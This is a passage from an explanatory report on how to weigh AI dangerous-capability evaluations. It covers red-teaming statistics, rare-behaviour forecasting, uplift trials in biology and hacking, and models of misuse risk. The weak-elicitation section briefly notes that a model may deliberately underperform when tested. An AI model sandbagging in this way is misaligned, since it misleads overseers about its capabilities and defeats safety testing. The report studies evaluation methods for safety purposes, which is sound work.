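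She also finds that, for 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful output when the higher rate is above about 0.13%. At a rate of 1%, the model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. A single harmful output supports the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%, whereas a clean result always supports the lower rate. The clean result therefore outweighs a contrary harmful output only when the higher rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. One reproduced harmful output nearly settles whether the model can produce such output at all, whatever the rate, while a clean result is almost no evidence on that question.

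These figures depend on several assumptions, including the choice to compare a rate with half that rate, which makes the hypotheses hard to tell apart. But comparing 0.1% with zero instead would only lower the ratio from 0.77 to 0.59, so the main conclusion about rare harms still holds.

Lack of independence is a more serious problem, because test writers often produce many similar prompts from a few templates. The standard correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a test with no successes rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation for exact work.

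Repeated sampling can cause the same confusion. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and its model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of the prompts. The card does not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can estimate the rate per prompt but not per response. If a human attacker sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, the messages together count as one independent trial in Kaur's terms.

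Making a test better at distinguishing dangerous models from acceptable ones can strengthen a negative result far more than making the test larger. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.11. If each prompt in a fixed set succeeded 0.1% of the time on a dangerous model and 0.05% on an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 clean results to match this. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and testers would have to measure the actual rates. They can estimate the first by checking how often their procedure detects the capability in a positive control, a model already known to have it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. Publishing it would make negative results much easier to weigh. The second rate is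 harder to estimate because it requires models known to be acceptable.

### From small tests to rare events

If a harmful behaviour occurs once in a million requests, there is a 99% chance that it won't appear in a test of 10,000 requests, but it would be expected to occur 100 times in 100 million requests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need to test about 3 million requests without an occurrence.

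Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get more information from each test query than whether one response was harmful. They estimate the query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. A query that elicited no harmful response in one test might still have an elicitation probability of 1%, which is an early sign of trouble. The riskiest queries account for much of the danger, so the researchers study how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

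They convert each elicitation probability q into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests a straight-line relationship among the highest scores:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. To predict the riskiest query among 100,000, it finds the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed.

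Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using small samples to forecast the riskiest query in sets of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one response in a whole deployment would be harmful. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. A developer could use forecasts this accurate as a warning that a problem is likely to appear, but not to certify that it won't.

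Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled full responses, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases when the riskiest query would work more than half the time. The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the test queries, but real attackers adapt. The researchers checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to 100 million spans five.

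Averages across requests can mislead, as averages across tasks do. A success rate of one in a million may come from one request in 100,000 that works 10% of the time. Anyone who finds that request can repeat it and will probably succeed within ten tries.

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed estimating low success rates on long tasks by dividing a task into milestones, estimating the chance of reaching each one from the one before, and multiplying the results. Suppose a task has two milestones and the model passes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task once in 400 attempts on average. A hundred full runs would have a 78% chance of producing no successes, but a hundred runs at each milestone would produce about five successes per milestone, which is enough for a rough estimate.

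When a model could not get past a milestone, the team had it propose several next steps, ranked by the probability it assigned to each. An expert then chose the first one that seemed to make progress. If the expert chose option i, the team multiplied the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) checked both methods on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, so that the true success rates could be measured. The milestone method worked well when a run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone in order. When any run with the right final answer counted, the method underestimated the success rate, and the true rate fell outside its 97.5% confidence interval on seven of the ten tasks. The models had found other routes to the answer, such as skipping a milestone.

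The expert method did worse. Its multiplier is at most one half, even for a step that the model would always get right, so ten trivial steps reduce the estimate to less than one in a thousand. On one task in the team's forum post, *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, the model gave the right final answer in 91% of runs, but the milestone estimate was 56% and the expert estimate was 0.2%. Ten fairly easy tasks are a small sample, but both methods underestimated the model's success rate, which makes a model look safer than it is. Milestones can still give good estimates for tasks that have only one route.

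### Weak elicitation

All of these calculations concern the success rate under the test's conditions. More attempts make the estimate more precise but can't show how the model would do with better prompts or tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one common type of software flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. If the original testers had seen 50 successes in 1,000 independent attempts, their upper limit would have been below 7%. That limit would have been correct for their setup but about ten times too low for the model with better tools.

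Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's best performance. This is consistent with the formula for zero successes, because the formula bounds the success rate in one setup, while their conclusion covers every setup that anyone might devise. Their conclusion is hard to dispute as a claim about what evaluations can establish with certainty.

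Failing to find everything a model could do is less of a problem when testing for misuse, because testers only need to get more out of the model than attackers will. Testers can have large advantages, including access to a version without refusal training and the ability to train it further on the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if attackers steal the model's weights, and a state agency may match the testers' skill in any case. A model may also deliberately underperform when tested, which would make a negative result misleading.

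Evaluators can see some signs of weak elicitation in the test itself. METR (2024) advises them to check that the model follows instructions, uses its tools in the right format and makes a reasonable attempt at the task. It also advises testing the strongest available version of the model. If a model fails because it keeps formatting its commands wrongly, its failures are poor evidence about the skill being tested, and more failures of the same kind would not strengthen that evidence.

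Even good elicitation may become outdated, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore holds that an argument from inability needs a large margin of safety. Slightly better tools are unlikely to make a model dangerous if it fails even much easier versions of a task, but they may be enough if it fails only at the last step. UK AISI similarly accepts such arguments for systems with low capability, but says that confidence in them should fall as test results approach the threshold. By this standard, arguments from inability are becoming harder to make for the strongest models, at least in hacking, where these models now complete long attacks on simulated networks.

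### The proxy assumption

Testers usually can't test the harmful act itself. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, they can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help. Instead, they use proxy tasks, such as multiple-choice questions about the process, and draw conclusions about the real task from the results.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that failure on a proxy task can show that a model is safe only if success on the proxy is necessary for success on the dangerous task. If there is another route to the harm, a model could fail every proxy and still be dangerous. For example, a developer might test whether a model can write an exploit from scratch, although an attacker could get into the same system by having the model adapt a published one. If the model failed all 10,000 attempts, the developer could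 put an upper bound of 0.03% on its success rate, but only for a skill that the attacker doesn't need.

A negative claim therefore needs a different kind of test from a positive one. Success on an easy practice network doesn't show that a model could succeed on a well-defended one, but a model that repeatedly fails on the easy network despite good elicitation will probably fail on a harder one of the same kind. Success on a very difficult test is impressive, but a model that fails it may still be able to do something easier that is harmful. Even an easy test can mislead if the obstacle that stops the model is irrelevant to the real task. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, got stuck in the office-computing part of "Cooling Tower" before it reached the industrial systems.

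Barnett and Thiergart add that testers must have considered every route to harm that an attacker might find. They think testers with enough expert knowledge of how attackers work could in principle justify these assumptions for misuse. But they see no clear way to do so for an AI system acting on its own, which might find routes that no person would think of. They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, defend them under review by outside experts, and halt development if the defence is inadequate. They also believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so applying the rule strictly might halt most frontier development. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the halt, because an outside expert who knows of another route to the harm could point it out.

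## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Testing a model alone does not show what people can do with it. Uplift trials measure that directly.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in a threat model, usually novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group has only ordinary tools, and the treatment group has those tools plus an AI model. Random assignment should make the groups similar in ability and motivation, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is probably the cause.

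The researchers choose an outcome in advance, such as finishing a task within eight weeks, and count how many people in each group achieve it. If the share is p0 in the control group and p1 in the treatment group, there are three common ways to express the uplift:

- absolute difference = p1 − p0
- risk ratio = p1 / p0
- odds ratio = [p1/(1 − p1)] / [p0/(1 − p0)]

Statisticians use "risk" for the chance of any outcome, including success. A rise from 5% to 15% is a difference of 10 percentage points, a risk ratio of 3 and an odds ratio of about 3.4. A rise from 50% to 80% has a smaller risk ratio, 1.6, but a larger difference, 30 points, and a larger odds ratio, 4. If a report gives one of these ratios without the two success rates, readers can't tell how many more people succeeded. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly avoids "uplift"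 as a main term because the word doesn't specify the study design or the quantity that researchers are estimating.

The result is a frequency claim in which each person counts as one attempt. The success rate describes people of a certain kind who use certain models for a certain time, so it can change even when the model does not, for example if participants get better training. It can also differ greatly from the model's own success rate. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models alone scored 49% on one molecular-biology test, while novices using models scored 25%.

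### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, and received hourly pay plus a bonus for completing the study.

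The trial had five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Participants knew the goal of each task but got no instructions and had to work out which materials to use. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, scientific databases and videos, and could read online forums but not post on them. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

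The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The table gives the effect of AI access on each outcome, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Difference in percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
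| Core task: cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Second core task | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Third core task | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Preparatory skill | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measurement task | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but the interval for each task includes the possibility of no difference. The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. These figures count the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

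That second comparison is weaker evidence, because access to AI may have influenced who stayed. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple tests. They argue that a correction would be too conservative because each task involves a separate skill. With a Bonferroni correction, the result would have needed a p-value below 0.0125 to be statistically significant.

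Participants with AI also made more progress on tasks they did not finish. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. In cell culture, participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

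### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could detect only a very large effect. Five people finished without AI, so 13 people in the AI group (17%) would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if ten had finished with AI, twice as many as without it, the difference would not have been significant.

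Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, 19% without AI and 40% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the effect. At the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%. By standard approximations, the trial would have needed 250 to 280 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

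The confidence interval, which runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9, is more informative than the label "not significant". Whether it is reassuring depends on the smallest effect that would matter. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not cause a rise of 10 points in this setting, but it can't rule out a rise of 5 points.

The result does count strongly against the very large effects that many people expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the result was known. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The median forecasts were that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. In the AI group, 27% would have been about 21 people, but four finished.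 The virologists' median forecasts were further off, at 30% without AI and 40% with it.

### Trials with written and computer-based tasks

Clear uplift has appeared in trials where participants answer questions or write plans. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology tasks to do on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI access could use several models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. After statistical adjustment, AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

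The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect. The design was weaker than in the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, so much of the evidence comes from a few individuals. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

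On one long task, AI access did not help. Participants with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of the model's advantage because nobody needed to search for the right source. The size of the uplift therefore depends on what the control group has as well as on the model.

The UK government's testers also found a clear effect on a written task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible laboratory instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with non-experts who had only the internet. AISI gives no success rates with this figure, so its practical meaning is hard to judge. It could mean that AI raised the success rate from 5% to about 20%, or from 50% to about 82%.

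Developers run their own, smaller trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic's 2025 testing. These ratios compare scores for written plans, not the number of people who could carry out an attack. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found Anthropic's threshold for serious concern hard to interpret. The threshold was five times the internet-only score of 25%, which would be 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%.

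Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with the help of either Beam or Kimi K3, a model that was already available. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The trial tested whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from existing models. Because it had no internet-only group, it could not show how much either model helps a novice. Even a precise finding of no difference would not rule out that both models help a great deal.

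### A trial of computer hacking

Participants in a hacking trial can carry out the whole task on a computer, so the trial can measure completed attacks without a laboratory. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run such a trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) divided 157 people of different skill levels into groups with and without AI (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

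The researchers set three multi-stage attacks and generally found no statistically significant increase in completion rates with AI access. Hardly anyone finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. An 18-point difference can easily fail to reach significance in small groups. If each group had 40 novices and about half succeeded, the 95% interval would extend roughly 22 points either side of the estimate.

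AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that it came from a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, this comparison would understate the speed advantage.

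| Trial | Participants | Outcome | Effect of AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Completing three laboratory tasks | 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with it; not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | About 5% without AI, over 17% with it |
| AISI | Non-experts | Writing feasible laboratory instructions | Odds 4.7 times as high |
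| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people of mixed skill | Completing the easiest of three simulated attacks | 18 points higher for novices, 5 for technical participants |

### Why the effects differ

The two biology trials measured very different outcomes, but participants in both used models of the same generation, so the age of the models does not explain the gap between the results. Someone who gets a written answer from a model can submit it at once, but in a laboratory that person also has to carry it out, notice when something has gone wrong and correct it. The main laboratory outcome also required success on all three core tasks. If a person has a 40% chance on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing them all is 6.4%, so even real help with one task may hardly change the overall success rate.

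Many researchers attribute the poor laboratory results to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) analyses the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models often gave incorrect advice. Some of the failures were therefore due to incorrect advice, which is easier to fix than a lack of manual skill. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

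Safeguards also differed between the trials. In the hacking trial, half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. The laboratory trial ran with its classifiers switched off, so its result doesn't measure how well they work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from different types of study, and recommends measuring separately how much AI helps with finding information, planning, solving problems and doing the physical work.

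### The case that trials understate uplift

Attackers may be better at using AI than the participants were. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model can often help more when given a picture of the problem. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, points out that such trials measure a model's capability and its users' skill together. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and people may later build tools that make the same models more useful. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues often did worse than the models alone, which suggests the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

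Hong and colleagues note, however, that people who used AI more did not do significantly better at cell culture. But the odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval of 0.71 to 2.73, so this is another non-significant result that does not rule out a real effect. AISI, by contrast, reports that novices in its laboratory studies who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding establishes whether heavier use helps, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much each person used the model. More motivated or capable people may have used it more.

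Time limits may also hide uplift. The participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the subject at home, whereas a determined attacker could work for months. With more time, the AI group might have turned its lead at the intermediate stages into more completed tasks. But the internet group might also have caught up, since much of the benefit of AI in cell culture was speed.

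Most trials also recruit novices, but trained groups could be attackers too. They already have the practical skills that novices lack and can more easily spot bad advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms, but that even a modest improvement in their abilities could matter more. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3% among novices and from 40% to 50% among trained people. The novices' rate triples, but it rises by only two percentage points, compared with 10 for the trained people. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

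### The case that trials overstate uplift

Real attackers face obstacles that the trials remove. Participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and some of their tasks were simplified. They did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project or hide what they were doing. Ho and Berg warn that a trial may overstate uplift if its substitute task is too simple or if it provides infrastructure that a real attacker would struggle to get. Trials of written plans leave out even more, because nobody has to make the plan work.

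These simplifications make success more common in a trial than in reality, but they do so for both groups. They exaggerate the difference between the groups only if AI helps less with the omitted parts than with the tested ones. For example, the trial will overstate the real uplift if the model can't help someone get equipment, but could understate it if the model is good at planning purchases and solving practical problems.

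Participants' motivation could also bias the results in either direction. Paid volunteers may give up where a committed attacker would persist, so trials may record too few successes. But if some of the "onboarding" uplift in the hacking trial came from AI encouraging novices to keep going, someone already determined would gain less from the AI's help. Righetti thinks nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the effect in real life, and he recommends research to find out.

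### Results that go out of date

The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and a trial of that size cannot easily keep up with new releases. According to Righetti, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four leading models while the participants were still working. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that developers use for each release are reliable.

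As models improve, negative results become outdated sooner than positive ones. If novices could write feasible instructions with a model from 2025, they can probably do so with a better one, unless its safeguards stop them. But mid-2025 models not clearly raising laboratory completion rates is weak evidence about how much Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would help, especially now that newer models give more accurate advice. After seeing the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected about 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. They had greatly overestimated the first result, so only a new trial can show whether 7% is too low.

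## Estimating the probability of real misuse

Analysts estimate the probability of an attack by combining what they know about a model with estimates of how many people might attempt one, what might stop them and how much damage they would do. Even a well-run uplift trial can't show how likely an attack is, because none of its participants are attackers.

### From capability to harm

Analysts usually break the path from capability to harm into factors and multiply them. One version uses these:

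- A, the number of actors who might make a serious attempt
- f, the average number of attempts each of them makes in a year
- p0, the chance that an attempt would succeed without AI if nobody intervened
- p1, the same chance with the model's full help
- g, the share of attempts in which the actor gets that help despite the safeguards
- b, the chance that an otherwise successful attempt gets past outside defences, such as the police or a company's security team
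- H, the average harm from a success

The chance q that an attempt causes harm, and the average number of harmful events in a year, λ, are then

q = b × [p0 + g(p1 − p0)]

λ = A × f × q

From these come the two results that decision-makers usually want:

P(at least one harmful event in a year) = 1 − e^(−λ)

expected annual harm = λ × H

The formula for P is a version of the earlier 1 − (1 − q)^N that also works when the number of attempts is an average, such as one every five years. Both versions assume that attempts are independent.

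Suppose, as an invented example, that ten groups each make an attempt every five years on average, or two attempts a year in total. If nobody intervened, 2% of attempts would succeed without AI and 10% would succeed with a model's full help. The model's safeguards fail in a quarter of attempts, and outside defences stop half of the attacks that would otherwise work. Each attempt's chance of success is then 0.5 × [2% + 0.25 × (10% − 2%)], or 2%. The annual probability of at least one success is 3.9%, compared with 2.0% without AI. If each success does $50 million of damage, AI raises the expected annual harm from $1 million to $2 million.

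In this example, people in a trial would be five times as likely to succeed with the model's help, but the annual probability only doubles because most attackers don't get that help. The annual probability would be 9.5% without safeguards and 2.4% with safeguards that failed in 5% of attempts.

The number of attempts matters just as much. The table keeps the chance of harm at 2% per attempt.

| Attempts a year | Annual chance of at least one success | Average time between successes |
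|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 250 years |
| 2 | 4% | 25 years |
| 20 | 33% | 2.5 years |

The model's capability is the same in all three rows, so a developer could measure the success rate perfectly and still not know which row applies. If all three rows were equally likely, the annual probability would be the average of their probabilities, about 12%, which is three times the figure in the middle row.

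The factors can also affect one another. If news that a model helps attackers raised the number of attempts from two to four a year, the annual probability in the example would rise from 3.9% to 7.7%. Attempts could also become more frequent if they became cheaper.

### A model of bioterrorism risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a chain of this kind for the research organisation GovAI. His threat model covers only cases in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, make and release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He based his inputs on past attacks, comparisons with other kinds of event, interviews and a survey of experts and forecasters.

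He divides potential attackers into three groups. His central estimates, before any help from AI, are:

| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside trial conditions | 67% | 26% | 26% |
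| Number who would try in a year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

Righetti's tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation uses it as the share who succeed. He estimates that a released virus has about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people.

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing a value for every input from its range. The simulations give an annual probability of 0.15%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%, and about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

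Righetti then supposes that a future AI system produces two test results. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%. In a second trial, graduates write attack plans with its help, and an expert panel rates the plans as satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the annual probability would rise to 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) and the expected deaths to 14,000. He values the difference at about $100 billion a year. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was good evidence against a rise of 10 percentage points, although its tasks were different, so mid-2025 models probably did not meet the first condition.

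Only part of the increase in risk follows from the trial result. Righetti also assumes that AI makes the other two groups more capable, and that twice as many graduates and others would try because success would seem more likely. Multiplying his central estimates shows how much each assumption adds:

| Change to the inputs | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.5% |
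| PhDs and others also become more capable | 0.7% |
| More graduates and others also try | 1.1% |

The trial would measure only the first of these changes. Nearly half of the total increase comes from the assumption that more people would try, which no test of a model can check. The likely attackers also change. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline probability, but with AI, graduates account for about 60% of the probability.

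Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual probability was 0.1% without the AI system and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's figures. But they had read a draft containing his reasoning and estimates, which may have moved their answers closer to his. Their answers also varied so widely that some people's ranges did not overlap.

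### Forecasts that depend on test results

A simpler approach is to ask people for the final probability directly. In 2025, Bridget Williams and colleagues did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that risk would change in 13 scenarios about AI capabilities.

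| Condition | Median expert's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The last two rows are the most useful for policy because they show the same capability with and without protection. The experts thought that safeguards and screening together would remove most of the added risk. They were forecasting the effect of protections that work as described, so their forecast is not evidence that existing protections work that way.

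Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers then ran the test with the biosecurity group SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. A consistent forecaster who had answered 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists should now move to 1.5%. Such a forecaster's overall probability is an average of the probabilities with and without the condition, weighted by how likely the condition is. The two answers therefore imply that the forecaster saw at most a 20% chance of AI matching the virologists.

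A later survey suggests people may not update this way. Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question after the o3 result, and the median was again 0.3%. The panel was different, the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and some respondents may not have known about o3. But once a model passed the test, people may also have decided that passing it was weaker evidence of real danger than they had thought. Conditional forecasts are therefore a weak basis for setting a capability threshold in advance.

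A quarter of the 77 forecasters gave a probability of 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. After they learned that AI had not clearly helped novices in the laboratory trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they were asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. That is slightly more than double the original 0.3%, while the imagined success rate was five times as high with AI, so the forecasters evidently thought that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

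Their estimates were also closer together in the second survey. The trial may have settled some disagreements, but the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and people sometimes move towards a group's view without new evidence.

These forecasts (0.3%) and Righetti's baseline (0.15%) measure different things, so their similarity is not evidence for either figure. Parry and colleagues counted accidental as well as deliberate releases, and did not limit the question to very small groups. Righetti counted only deliberate attacks by such groups, but included epidemics with a tenth as many deaths.

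### Estimates for cyberattacks

Cybercrime is far more common than bioterrorism, so analysts have more data about it, but they still need judgement to connect a model's test score to an attacker's chance of success. In a pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked experts to make this connection for one step of an attack on a large company (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). The step was creating and deploying malware after the attackers had got in by deceiving an employee.

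Professional forecasters had already estimated that a criminal group had a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The researchers showed the experts five tasks of increasing difficulty from the hacking test Cybench. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if its AI model could solve that task but none harder. Their estimates were 30% to 35% for models of that time and 40% to 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

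Seven experts finished the exercise, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding the question. The other five had worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. On the fourth task, the three experts in one group gave final answers of 55% to 60%, while both experts in the other gave 33%. The average is 48%, which none of the five gave as an answer. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard problems would help them a great deal. The second thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, unlike the isolated puzzles in a test. Asking more experts would show how common each view is, but only evidence from real attacks or from trials with people could show which is right.

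The experts disagreed partly about the word "can". They asked whether a model that "can" solve a task does so once or consistently, and in one attempt or several, and they answered with slightly different assumptions. A risk estimate can therefore be as ambiguous as the capability claim it starts from, even though it looks more precise.

A larger project followed in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine complete types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state hackers. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success to give an expected annual loss. The chance of success is itself a product of steps:

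P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Small improvements compound in such a chain. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. If AI raises each step to 70%, the attack succeeds 16.8% of the time, more than twice as often.

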